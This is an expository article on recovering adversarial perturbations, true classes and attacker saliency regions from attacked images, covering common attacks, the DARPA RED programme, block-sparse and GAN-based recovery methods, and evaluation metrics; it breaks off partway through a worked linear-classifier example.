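# Recovering Adversarial Perturbations and Attacker Saliency Regions from Attacked Images

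## What it means to recover an attack from an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier assigns it to the wrong category. Most research concerns how to make such pictures or defend against them. A smaller body of research concerns how to work out from the altered picture what the attacker added, what the original looked like, and which parts of the image the attack relied on. This is usually called reverse engineering of deceptions, or RED, after a programme that the US military's research agency announced in 2020.

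### Classifiers and perturbations

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, typically between 0 and 1, with one brightness value per pixel for a greyscale image and three for a colour image. A neural network turns this list into one score per category, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities. The predicted label is the category with the highest probability. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes classifiers in these terms. Two pictures can get the same label from quite different logits.

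Write x for the untouched, or benign, image and δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to its pixel values. The adversarial example is then

x' = x + δ

and the victim model is the classifier that the attacker computed δ to fool. One case will serve as an example throughout this section. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, show a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, with a perturbation that changes the predicted label to "shower curtain".

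Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes can have a large effect. A simple linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises each value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With illustrative values of ε = 0.007 and weights of magnitude 0.01, the score rises by about 10.5, although each input value changes by less than 1% of its range. Random noise of the same size would typically change the score by only about 0.03, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. On GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, an attack with ε = 0.007 changed the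 label of a photograph.

Unlike ordinary noise, δ has signs that follow the classifier used to create the attack. This is a reason to expect δ to be informative, but also to distrust rough estimates of it. In the simple classifier above, an estimate with three quarters of the signs right keeps only half of the effect, and one with half of them right keeps none.

### Size limits and the common attacks

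An attacker who wants the change to stay invisible needs to limit its size, which can be measured in several ways. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. For example, in an image with four pixels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the perturbation (3, −4, 0, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 7, an ℓ2 norm of 5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 4. For the perturbation (2, −2, 2, 2), they are 8, 4 and 2, so it is larger by ℓ1 but smaller by ℓ2 and ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ limit of 2 would therefore allow only the second perturbation, while an ℓ1 limit of 7 would allow only the first.

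Papers usually write the limit as ε and often give it as a fraction of 255. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 means that no pixel value changes by more than eight steps. Changing every pixel by some amount uses no more of this limit than changing one pixel by that amount, so these perturbations tend to cover the whole picture. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these norms matches human perception exactly.

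Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, as in the shower curtain example, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The finished image does not always show which kind was used, since an untargeted attack could also have produced "shower curtain".

Most experiments on recovery use a few attack methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's error, then moves all values by ε at once: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where J is the error, θ the classifier's weights and y the true label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the result back inside the size limit after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017)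 made PGD a standard test, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks (CW) use optimisation to find a very small change that produces a chosen label. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates the boundaries between labels by flat surfaces, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. Its perturbations were on average about a fifth the size of FGSM's. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs two versions of PGD and two other attacks, with no settings for the user to choose. In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker instead overwrites one limited area of the picture with a conspicuous pattern and leaves the rest alone.

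Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points around the same image. The runs ended far apart, in directions nearly at right angles to one another, yet they raised the classifier's error by almost the same amount. Many perturbations can therefore work about equally well for the same photograph, classifier and size limit. An analyst who had the original photograph and reran the attack on it would probably get a δ that works but differs from the attacker's.

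### The recovery problem

Gong and colleagues formalized the problem. The analyst has the adversarial example x' and either the victim model f or, if the analyst cannot inspect f, a known classifier f̂ as a substitute model. The analyst must estimate δ and use it to infer the image's true class and the attacker saliency region, the area of the image through which the attack acts on the classifier.

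The equation x' = x + δ has two unknowns, so any picture could be x for some choice of δ. Outside knowledge narrows the possibilities: the perturbation is small, the original is presumably an ordinary photograph, and the sum of the two misleads a classifier. Gong and colleagues supply this knowledge through training. They generate attacks themselves to get matching pairs of x' and x, then use the pairs to train a denoiser D, a network that estimates the benign image from the attacked one. Three quantities can be computed from its output.

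- The benign estimate is D(x'), which should equal x.
- The perturbation estimate is x' − D(x'), which should equal δ.
- The adversarial estimate is x + (x' − D(x')), the perturbation estimate added to the true benign image, which should equal x'.

In the earlier four-pixel image, x = (100, 120, 80, 60) and δ = (3, −4, 0, 0), so x' = (103, 116, 80, 60). If the denoiser returns (101, 119, 80, 61), the perturbation estimate is (2, −3, 0, −1) and the adversarial estimate is (102, 117, 80, 59).

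Although the analyst already has x', the adversarial estimate is useful for testing the perturbation estimate. If the denoiser has isolated the attack, adding what it removed to the clean photograph should mislead the victim model again. That test needs the true x, so it can be run only in the laboratory, where the researchers made the attack and kept the original. An investigator who had x could subtract it from x' and would not need a denoiser. Adding the perturbation estimate to the benign estimate instead would not test the denoiser, because the two always sum to x', however bad the denoiser is.

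The adversarial estimate differs from x' by the same amount as the benign estimate differs from x, but with the signs reversed. In the example, the two errors are (−1, 1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0, 1). Both estimates are therefore always equally accurate when measured in pixels. One can be better than the other only in how the classifier labels it, because an error that doesn't change the label of a clean photograph may still disable an attack. Both estimates fail if the denoiser returns its input unchanged. The perturbation estimate is then zero, so the benign estimate still gets the label "shower curtain" and the adversarial estimate is just the clean ptarmigan image.

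A person can usually identify the true class of a single photograph by looking at it, so recovering the class automatically is useful mainly when there are too many images to inspect. The saliency region is harder to recover. An FGSM perturbation changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, so the size of the changes doesn't show which ones mattered. Finding the region requires an attribution map, a heat map of the areas that most support a given label in a given classifier.

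### Detection, correction and identification

Three other tasks start from the same altered photograph and are easy to confuse with recovery. An adversarial detector decides whether someone has tampered with the ptarmigan image. Gong and colleagues consider detection simpler than recovery, because a rough measure of how far an input departs from normal can be enough to detect an attack, while an estimate of δ has to be right in detail. An investigator might run a detector first, then attempt recovery on the images it flags.

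A correction method returns the label "ptarmigan". The best-known correction method is purification, which cleans the input until the classifier labels it correctly, whether or not the removed part equals the attack. An experiment by Gong and colleagues shows that a method can restore the correct label without recovering the attack. They took images that PGD had attacked and ran PGD on them again, this time aiming at the true class. They helped this method by giving it the true class, the victim model and the size limit. In its strongest setting, it restored the right label for 99.8% of the images. But the resulting images were further from the originals than the attacked ones were, at an average Euclidean distance of 27.53 against 20.60, because the second attack had added a new perturbation on top of the old one. When the researchers computed adversarial estimates from these results, only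 4.8% got the same label as the attacked image. Their trained denoiser restored fewer labels, 83.2%, but was better at recovering the attack. Its average distance from the originals was 11.73, and 97.4% of its adversarial estimates got the same label as the attacked image.

The third task is to name the algorithm. For the ptarmigan, the answer might be "PGD", perhaps with the size limit and number of steps. This can be done without estimating δ. In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) identified attacks and their settings from statistics of the attacked image, such as how often particular pixel values occur next to each other. An exact δ would help identify the algorithm, but knowing the algorithm does not determine δ, because different runs of PGD can end at different perturbations.

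### An earlier approach through queries

*AdvMind* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the closest earlier work that Gong and colleagues cite, uses a different kind of evidence. It considers an attacker who cannot inspect the victim model and can only send it images and read the scores it returns. To find out how to change an image, the attacker sends a batch of slight variations on it, estimates the best direction from the scores, changes the image in that direction, and repeats the process.

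The model's operator sees all of these queries. AdvMind treats the centre of each batch as the attacker's current image and the line from one centre to the next as the attacker's direction. It then compares that direction with the one that would lead towards each possible label and takes the closest match as the probable target. A careful attacker can mix in decoy queries, so AdvMind estimates the centres with a method that still works when up to about 40% of the queries are decoys. It can also slightly distort the model's answers to draw out more revealing queries. On average, it identified the target with over 75% accuracy after fewer than three batches.

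AdvMind is useful while an attack is in progress, because the operator learns the target before the attacker reaches it. It does little for somebody who has only the finished image. If a targeted attack has succeeded, the target is simply the label that the victim model now gives the image. An attacker who prepares the image on a private copy of the model, or on a similar model, leaves no trail of queries to analyze. AdvMind also does not try to reconstruct the perturbation δ.

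### Why anyone wants it, and the DARPA programme

Recovering an attack is mainly useful for forensics. After a classifier fails on a manipulated image, an investigator wants to know what the manipulation was, how it worked and who might be behind it. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) reasoned in its official programme notice, *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020), that recovering the tools and processes behind an attack "may aid in identifying an adversary". DARPA wanted methods that automatically identify an attack's toolchain (the set of programs and steps that produced it), and databases to store the results. The programme extended well beyond attacks on classifiers to falsified images, video, audio and text meant to deceive people.

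Route Fifty's news report on the announcement, *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks*, gives more of the agency's thinking on what an attack could reveal about the attacker. Signs that an attacker had slightly modified a public tool would suggest they had the skill to do so. A perturbation unlike any on file might indicate a highly skilled attacker with considerable resources.

This is sensible, but it does little to identify the person behind an attack. FGSM fits on one line, and the code for the other common attacks is public, so thousands of people could run them. AutoAttack's users choose no settings, so its attacks should be especially hard to trace to a particular user. Grouping attacks by tool looks more realistic. If fifty manipulated images turn up in different places, it is useful to know that forty came from the same software, even when nobody can say who ran it.

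DARPA planned two phases, the first for algorithms that identify toolchains and the second for databases large enough to support attribution and defence. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2020) reported that DARPA also hoped for methods that need little or no advance knowledge of the tools, sort attacks into families without supervision, learn a new signature from a few examples, and handle internet volumes of material. The work of Gong and colleagues, which the programme funded, falls well short of these hopes because their denoiser was trained on tens of thousands of attacked images made with three known attack methods.

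It is hard to say whether the programme is still running. It began under DARPA's AI Exploration scheme. According to Engineer Live's *Massive AI investment announced*, projects in that scheme are supposed to start within three months of an announcement and establish feasibility within 18 months of the award. On that timetable, RED would have finished around spring 2022. But a Pentagon listing from May 2022, DOT&E's *RED* (2022), still names a project lead, and in November 2023 The Washington Times (2023) reported, citing DARPA's website, that a new manager was in charge. In early 2026 the programme's web page, DARPA's *RED*, still described its aims in the present tense and gave no end date or results. The page is weak evidence of current activity, since an agency can leave an old page up for years.

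The research did outgrow the programme's first call. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, hosted a tutorial on the subject in 2023, and a year later Yao, Guo and colleagues (2024) published a survey of about a hundred pages, *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks*. Its first half, on attacks against classifiers, covers how to recover perturbations and saliency regions, and what an adversarial example reveals about the victim model. Earlier researchers had inferred the design of hidden models by querying them and studying the answers, but here the analyst has only the attacked images. The second half covers pictures meant to deceive people, and how to identify which generative model made an image and which parts somebody altered. Five of the survey's eight authors also wrote the 2022 paper with Gong, and the chapter on perturbations presents that paper's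 method, so the survey is better read as the group's own account of the field than as an outside assessment.

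## When the perturbation can be recovered exactly

Any image could be the original for some choice of δ, so exact recovery needs assumptions about images, attacks or both that leave only the true way to split x' into an original and a perturbation.

### An example in three dimensions

In a simple example, each picture has only three pixel values. Class-1 pictures all lie on the first axis, like (1, 0, 0) or (0.7, 0, 0), and class-2 pictures all lie on the second. Attacks on class-1 pictures lie on the third. An analyst who knows this and receives (1, 0, 0.1) can split it in only one way, into the picture (1, 0, 0) and the perturbation (0, 0, 0.1), because the first value must come from the picture and the third from the attack.

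If the attack direction instead lies along the class-2 axis, the same attack on the same image gives (1, 0.1, 0). The 0.1 could be an attack, a trace of class 2 in an unattacked image, or a mix of the two, such as 0.04 of one and 0.06 of the other. A rule that every image belongs to a single class would settle this case, but looking only for the fewest components would not, because "class 1 plus attack" and "class 1 plus class 2" both have two.

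Small errors can ruin the recovery well before the two directions coincide. Suppose the attack direction makes an angle of about 6° with the class-2 axis. The split is still unique, and dividing the third pixel value by the sine of the angle, about 0.1, gives the size of the attack. An error of 0.01 in the third pixel then shifts the estimate by about 0.1, which is as large as the attack itself.

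Mathematicians call this kind of problem demixing. *Sharp recovery bounds for convex demixing, with applications* (McCoy and Tropp, 2012) shows that when two structures are randomly oriented relative to each other, the difficulty of demixing them depends only on their total complexity. An attacker doesn't choose a direction at random, so this result does not carry over directly.

### Redundancy in the picture

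Assumptions about pictures help because they make pixels partly redundant. In *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*, Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly what can still be recovered when an adversary corrupts a few measurements. Suppose three instruments measure one quantity, two measure another, and at most one of the five readings is wrong. If the readings are 5, 5, 5, 2 and 3, the first quantity is certainly 5, but the second could be 2 or 3. In general, a linear quantity can be recovered despite q arbitrary corruptions if the analyst could still compute it after deleting any 2q of the measurements.

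An image records each pixel only once, so without assumptions about the picture, a single changed pixel in an unknown place makes every pixel's value uncertain, even though nearly all of them are right. Faces are easier because photographs of one face in a fixed pose under varying light lie close to a nine-dimensional subspace, which leaves thousands of pixels to determine only nine unknown numbers. *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2011) uses this subspace structure for face recognition.

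Wright and Ma (2008) proved in *Dense Error Correction via L1-Minimization* that if the example pictures resemble one another closely enough, a simple optimization can recover a picture with errors in almost any fraction of its pixels below 100%. Their result holds in the limit of very large problems and for errors with random positions and signs. But the signs of an adversarial perturbation depend on the classifier, and an ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel. To recover δ in this setting, the analyst also needs a model of the attack.

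### Dictionaries of pictures and attacks

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, supplied one. They use two dictionaries, which are matrices with example images as columns. The first, Dₛ, holds training images, with one block of columns per class. The second, Dₐ, holds perturbations that the analyst computes on training images, with one block for each combination of class and attack type (ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞). Computing them requires access to the victim model. The assumption is that

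x' = Dₛcₛ + Dₐcₐ

where the lists of coefficients cₛ and cₐ give the amount of each column in the mixture. The first term is the picture and the second is the perturbation.

This equation alone doesn't determine the coefficients. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the researchers used 200 training images per class. This gives 2,000 columns of images and 6,000 of attacks, so there are 8,000 unknown coefficients but only 784 equations. The researchers therefore also assume block sparsity, which means that only a few blocks have nonzero coefficients. Here there should be two such blocks, because an attacked 7 should be a mixture of training 7s plus a mixture of attacks of one type on training 7s.

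A new 7 might plausibly resemble a mixture of old 7s, but it is less obvious why a new attack might resemble a mixture of old attacks. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks all start from the gradient g, which lists how fast the classifier's error rises with each pixel value. If g = (3, −4) and the size limit is 1, a single-step ℓ1 attack changes only the most sensitive pixel and gives (0, −1). The ℓ2 attack rescales the gradient to (0.6, −0.8), and the ℓ∞ attack keeps only its signs, giving (1, −1).

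The argument for mixing attacks applies to ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Images that switch the same units on and off form a region in which the logits are a fixed linear function of the pixels, plus a constant. Every gradient in the region then has the form g = Pv, where the matrix P has one column per class and is the same throughout the region, and v lists how the error changes with each logit. The gradients in a region are therefore all mixtures of the same few columns, so the gradient at a new image can be a mixture of the gradients at training images in that region.

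With two classes and the usual cross-entropy error, this works very well. The gradients at all images of one class in a region point the same way, so single-step attacks of a given type are identical. With ten classes, v can vary in nine dimensions, and reproducing a new gradient may take up to nine training images from the same region. Mixing gradients also differs from mixing attacks. The gradients (3, −1) and (−1, 3) add up to (2, 2), whose ℓ∞ attack is (1, 1). The two original gradients have ℓ∞ attacks (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no mixture of those gives (1, 1). Thaker and colleagues present the model as valid for all three attack types, but the argument transfers directly only to single-step ℓ2 attacks, which are rescaled gradients. For the other types, and for PGD attacks that cross several regions, the model is better regarded as an approximation.

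A new image must also share its region with training images of its own class. As support, the researchers cite work showing that networks can be trained to have large linear regions, but they trained their own networks in the ordinary way. They also assume that the training images in a region all belong to one class. For this they cite *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020), which describes these regions as small. More encouragingly, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) found that networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum, both before and during training. However, that maximum grows exponentially with depth, so the regions can still greatly outnumber the training images.

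### Finding the right blocks

The most direct approach would be to look for the solution with the fewest non-zero blocks. This is NP-hard, since it may require trying every combination. Thaker and colleagues therefore minimize the total length of the blocks' coefficient lists:

minimize Σᵢ‖cₛ[i]‖₂ + Σᵢⱼ‖cₐ[i][j]‖₂, subject to x' = Dₛcₛ + Dₐcₐ

Here i runs over the classes and j over the attack types. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. It also favours solutions that use few blocks. Coefficients of 3 and 4 add 5 to the objective if they are in the same block, but 7 if they are in different ones. In the toy example with the attack along the class-2 axis, all the competing explanations have an objective value of 1.1, so the programme does not distinguish between them.

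Real images never fit a dictionary perfectly, so in practice the method replaces the strict equation with a penalty on the mismatch between x' and its reconstruction. Two weights, λₛ and λₐ, control how strongly the solver avoids using blocks. Every coefficient becomes zero if the weights are too high, and the solver uses too many blocks if they are too low.

Their active-set algorithm chooses the weights as it goes and avoids working with the full dictionaries. It starts with no blocks and treats the whole image as unexplained. It finds the picture block and the attack block that correlate most strongly with the unexplained part, adds them to a list, and sets each weight to a fixed fraction of the corresponding correlation. It then solves the problem using only the blocks on the list, subtracts the result from the image, and repeats until the list stops growing.

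The final list may contain more than two blocks. To choose the class, the researchers keep the whole estimated attack, test each class's picture block separately, and pick the class with the smallest mismatch with x'. They choose the attack type the same way, but only among the attacks on that class. The chosen picture block also gives an estimate of the benign image, which they can pass to the original network.

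### The condition for recovery

Earlier theory did not quite fit this problem. Eldar and Mishali (2008), in *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, showed that convex optimization recovers block-sparse coefficients, and is stable under noise, if the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every block-sparse vector. A block with dozens of images of one face does not meet this condition, because different coefficients can produce the same picture. Elhamifar and Vidal allowed such redundant blocks but required every pair of subspaces to meet only at zero. Thaker and colleagues did not require this of every pair and gave a condition on angles instead.

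Scale every column to length 1. Let A be the columns in the two correct blocks, V the space of all their mixtures, and B the columns that belong to wrong explanations. The programme finds the correct class and attack type for attacked images in V if

γ(A) < θ(V, B)

The left side is the covering radius, the largest angle between any direction in V and the columns of A. It is small when the correct examples are spread evenly over V. The right side is the smallest angle between any direction in V and the columns of B, so it is large when the wrong examples point well away from V. With one column per block, these are ordinary angles to the nearest column, ignoring its sign. For blocks of m columns, the angle between a direction v of length 1 and a set of blocks is

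θ(v, B) = arccos(maxₖ ‖B[k]ᵀv‖₂ / √m)

where k runs over the blocks in the set.

In the toy example, A contains the first axis and the attack direction. They are perpendicular, so the direction halfway between them is 45° from each, and the covering radius is 45°. When attacks lie on the third axis, the class-2 axis is 90° from V and the condition holds. Tilting the attack towards the class-2 axis shrinks the right side of the condition, and the guarantee no longer applies once the angle between the attack and that axis falls to 45°. With perfect data, the programme still finds the right answer at 30°, because the three directions remain independent. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, although recovery does fail at 0°, where the two directions coincide.

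The condition does not limit the size of the attack, so it also covers images in which the attack outweighs the picture. This makes it stricter than necessary for analyzing faint perturbations. The researchers also proved a second version that requires checking only a special set of points in V. Their definition of B omits attacks of the correct type on other classes. These attacks can also account for the image, so a full check should include them.

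The theorem concerns only the class and attack type, but the exact perturbation can follow from it. If the correct picture subspace and attack subspace meet only at zero, x' can be divided between them in only one way, which determines δ exactly. If they also share nonzero vectors, part of the image could belong to either the picture or the attack, so δ is not uniquely determined. The class is still recoverable because both blocks belong to the same class.

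### Tests on faces and digits

Thaker and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on the Extended Yale B collection, which has photographs of 38 people under varying light. They chose the face photographs because they fit the subspace assumption. They attacked ordinary networks with PGD under each of the three size limits and obtained the following accuracies.

| Images and attack | Undefended network: class | Block-sparse method: class | Block-sparse method: attack type |
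|---|---|---|---|
| Yale B, ℓ∞ | 15.1% | 97% | 52% |
| Yale B, ℓ2 | 4.2% | 96% | 76% |
| Yale B, ℓ1 | 53.7% | 96% | 39% |
| Yale B, average | 24.3% | 96.3% | 55.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.03% | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 44.1% | 85.3% | 46% |
| MNIST, ℓ1 | 42.0% | 86.0% | 36.6% |
| MNIST, average | 28.7% | 82.8% | 51.9% |

The block-sparse method restores the class very well on faces and fairly well on digits. On MNIST, its average accuracy was higher than that of six networks trained on attacked images, the best of which averaged 73.6%. However, that network did better against ℓ∞ attacks, with 90.3%. The block-sparse method was also less accurate on clean digits than the undefended network, at 94% compared with 99%.

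The results for attack type are much weaker. On ℓ1 attacks, the method did little better than guessing among the three types, which would be right a third of the time. If the model, the recovery condition and the solver had all been exact, both accuracies would have been 100%. The researchers did not report the two angles for their dictionaries, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the condition failing.

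The method also identified the size limit correctly 65.7% of the time for three attack algorithms that were not in the MNIST dictionary. The rate for attacks in the dictionary was lower, at 51.9%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because none of the three new algorithms was an ℓ1 attack, the kind on which the method performs worst.

### Why naming the attack is harder

The perturbation is hard to recover mainly because it is small compared with the picture. In the toy example, a 10% error in modelling the picture would be as large as the whole attack. Such an error rarely changes which class fits best, but it can easily hide the differences between attack types.

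A simpler version of the method has no attack dictionary and represents the whole attacked image using only training images. On Yale B, it identified the right person 70.3% of the time, but the original network classified only 2.3% of its benign estimates correctly. The estimates were accurate enough for comparing blocks, but not for the network, which is sensitive to small errors. With the attack dictionary included, the network classified 91% of the benign estimates correctly.

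The attack types also resemble one another because they all derive from the same gradient. Identifying the attack type can also conflict with restoring the label. Stronger attacks on MNIST made the attack type easier to recognize but the digit harder. An attacker who changes the image by little more than the minimum needed therefore leaves less evidence of the method, even if the analyst can still restore the label.

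### Replacing the image dictionary with a generator

Photographs of everyday objects fit the picture model badly. Two photographs of dogs can differ in pose, background and breed, and their average is usually not a photograph of a dog. A follow-up paper, *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023), tested the older method on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The method restored the correct class only 17% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and identified the attack type 37.7% of the time.

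The follow-up replaces the picture dictionary with the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to turn a short list of numbers, z, into a realistic picture, G(z). The attack dictionary stays. The task is now to minimize

‖x' − G(z) − Dₐcₐ‖₂² + λΣᵢⱼ‖cₐ[i][j]‖₂

GAN inversion is the search for the z that reproduces a given picture. The algorithm first inverts x' as if it were clean. It then alternates between adjusting z to improve the picture and adjusting cₐ to improve the attack, for 500 rounds in the experiments. Finding a good starting point can take a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, the search began with 10,000 candidates for z and ran for 3,000 inversion steps.

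| Images | Class, 2022 method | Class, GAN method | Attack type, 2022 method | Attack type, GAN method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82.8% | 84.2% | 51.9% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 23.7% | 66.3% | 33.3% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17% | 78% | 37.7% | 56% |

The MNIST results support the explanation for why naming the attack type is harder. A better image model barely changed class accuracy but raised attack-type accuracy by 32 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 the gains are large but less certain, because the test used only 100 images. The new method was also worse than the old one at recognizing ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10 (44% against 63%). Thaker and colleagues suspect that the attack dictionary is the cause, because its justification covers fully connected networks and the CIFAR-10 classifier was a more complicated residual network.

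The follow-up's title refers to a proof that the algorithm converges linearly, meaning that each round reduces the remaining error by at least a fixed proportion. This is a weaker guarantee than it may sound. The main theorem covers the version without the penalty (λ = 0) and assumes that the true pair (z, cₐ) reproduces x' exactly. It also assumes a local error bound, which says that the slope of the objective is always at least proportional to the distance from the true pair:

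‖slope‖ ≥ μ · ‖distance from the true pair‖, for some μ > 0

If a second pair also reproduced x' exactly, the slope there would be zero but the distance would not, and the bound would fail. The theorem therefore assumes that the algorithm never encounters another pair that fits x' exactly, which is much of what an analyst would want proved. Without the penalty, such pairs are easy to find. If the attack dictionary can build any change, then every image the generator can produce will fit x' exactly when combined with an "attack" equal to the difference.

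The penalty discourages such explanations, and a second theorem covers that case under a similar assumption. It shows that the algorithm reaches the lowest value of the objective, but the pair that gives this value may not be the true one. The researchers confirmed that the error bound held in small simulated problems where they knew the answer. They only conjecture that it holds for real generators.

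Stronger generators could model photographs better, but they wouldn't remove the need for such assumptions. For diffusion models, which create pictures by gradually removing noise, there is a theorem that clean and attacked images become statistically alike as one adds noise. But *NADD* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the restored picture will belong to the original class.

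Exact recovery therefore remains a theoretical possibility for photographs. In both papers, Thaker and colleagues evaluated predictions of the class and attack type on real images, but did not measure how close the estimated δ came to the true one. Learned denoisers have been tested on this, although no comparable theorems exist for them.

### When the perturbation is known but the attacker is not

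Even a perfectly recovered δ has more than one possible explanation. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) describes an attacker by their beliefs about the model, the changes they can make, and their goal. For linear models, it proves that any perturbation is compatible with any choice of two of these, as long as the third is chosen to match.

Suppose an attacker changes one measurement twice as much as another. They may believe the model gives the first measurement twice the weight. Or they may believe the weights are equal but find that the second measurement takes twice as much effort to change. If effort rises with the square of the change, the perturbation would be the same in either case.

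In experiments, Choi and colleagues gave their method the clean inputs, the perturbations, and the general form of the attacker's decision problem. On two real datasets with linear models, it found attackers who would have behaved exactly as observed, but the estimated characteristics were further from the true ones than the initial guess was. Attacks on curved models gave more information about the attacker, because the best attack on such a model varies from input to input. With several attacks on quadratic models, the method recovered the attacker's capabilities and goals almost perfectly, but their beliefs about the model only partly.

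A wrong account of the attacker can still be useful for defence. Models trained against the inferred attackers gained about 90–100% of the robustness they would have gained from knowing the real attacker. But an investigator could not rely on the same inference to establish what the attacker knew or wanted.

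## Reconstruction error and agreement of predictions

Researchers have to measure how closely a denoiser recovers the perturbation from a photograph, because no theorem guarantees that it has recovered the right one. Gong and colleagues compare the estimates with the true images using pixel values, the victim model's predictions, and attribution maps. Pixel and prediction scores are easy to compute, but a denoiser can do well on either and still get the perturbation badly wrong.

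### Definitions

The test set consists of pairs (x', x), each an attacked image and its original. Reconstruction error is the average Euclidean distance between the benign estimate and the original:

reconstruction error = average of ‖D(x') − x‖₂

In the earlier four-pixel example, the errors of 1, −1, 0 and 1 give a distance of √3, or about 1.7, while the attack had a length of 5.

Prediction alignment uses the labels that the victim model assigns. Writing F for the predicted label,

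benign alignment = share of pairs with F(D(x')) = F(x)

adversarial alignment = share of pairs with F(x + x' − D(x')) = F(x')

Both formulas compare two predictions of the same model, and neither uses the true class. If the victim model labels a clean image of a ptarmigan "quail", a benign estimate labelled "quail" counts as a success and one labelled "ptarmigan" counts as a failure. This makes sense for a measure of recovery, because the model would make the same mistake on a perfect copy of the original. But benign alignment does not measure accuracy. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, attacked networks that labelled only 65–68% of clean images correctly on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. With a perfect denoiser, such a network would reach 100% benign alignment but still mislabel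 about a third of the images.

Adversarial alignment also requires the estimate to get the same wrong label as the attacked image, which is stricter than requiring it to fool the model. If the model labels the attacked ptarmigan "shower curtain" and the adversarial estimate "bath towel", the estimate fools the model but does not count as a match. This is reasonable for a targeted attack, since the attacker chose the label. In an untargeted attack, the particular wrong label may have been an accident, so the measure may underrate a good estimate.

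Labels also hide how close a result was. An estimate that keeps its label by a hair counts as much as one that reproduces every score. Gong and colleagues therefore also report logit distance, which uses the model's full list of scores, f:

benign logit distance = average of ‖f(D(x')) − f(x)‖₂

adversarial logit distance = average of ‖f(x + x' − D(x')) − f(x')‖₂

A large logit distance can leave the prediction unchanged, because the softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For example, a change from (2, 0) to (5, 3) has a distance of 4.2 but doesn't affect the probabilities. A change from (1.1, 1.0) to (1.0, 1.1) switches the label, even though the distance is only 0.14. The distance also grows with the number of categories and the scale of a network's scores, so it is best used to compare denoisers on the same victim models.

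### One error at two points

The benign and adversarial estimates miss their targets by the same error with opposite signs. If the denoiser returns x + r, where r is its error, the adversarial estimate is

x + x' − (x + r) = x' − r

Benign alignment therefore depends on whether adding r to the clean image changes its label, and adversarial alignment depends on whether subtracting r from the attacked image changes its label.

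A denoiser that returns its input unchanged has r = δ, so it scores zero on both alignments for every successful attack. When an attack fails, the clean and attacked images share a label, so this denoiser passes both tests. Failed attacks in a test set would therefore inflate the alignment scores. The reconstruction error of this denoiser is the average length of δ, which is the natural baseline for any other denoiser's error.

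In Gong and colleagues' main ImageNet test, the logit distances for their own denoiser were 37.07 on the benign side and 78.21 on the adversarial side. The same error evidently shifts the victim models' logits about twice as much near an attacked image as near a clean one, which is a good reason to run both tests. If the classifier were linear, a given error would shift the logits by the same amount for any image, and the two distances would be equal.

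### An example with a linear classifier

A linear classifier with 100 input pixels, each with a weight of +1 or −1, shows most clearly what the measures can miss. A positive score means "ptarmigan" and a negative score means "shower curtain". The clean image scores +1. The attacker moves each pixel by 0.03 against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 3, to −2. This perturbation has length 0.03 × √100 = 0.3.

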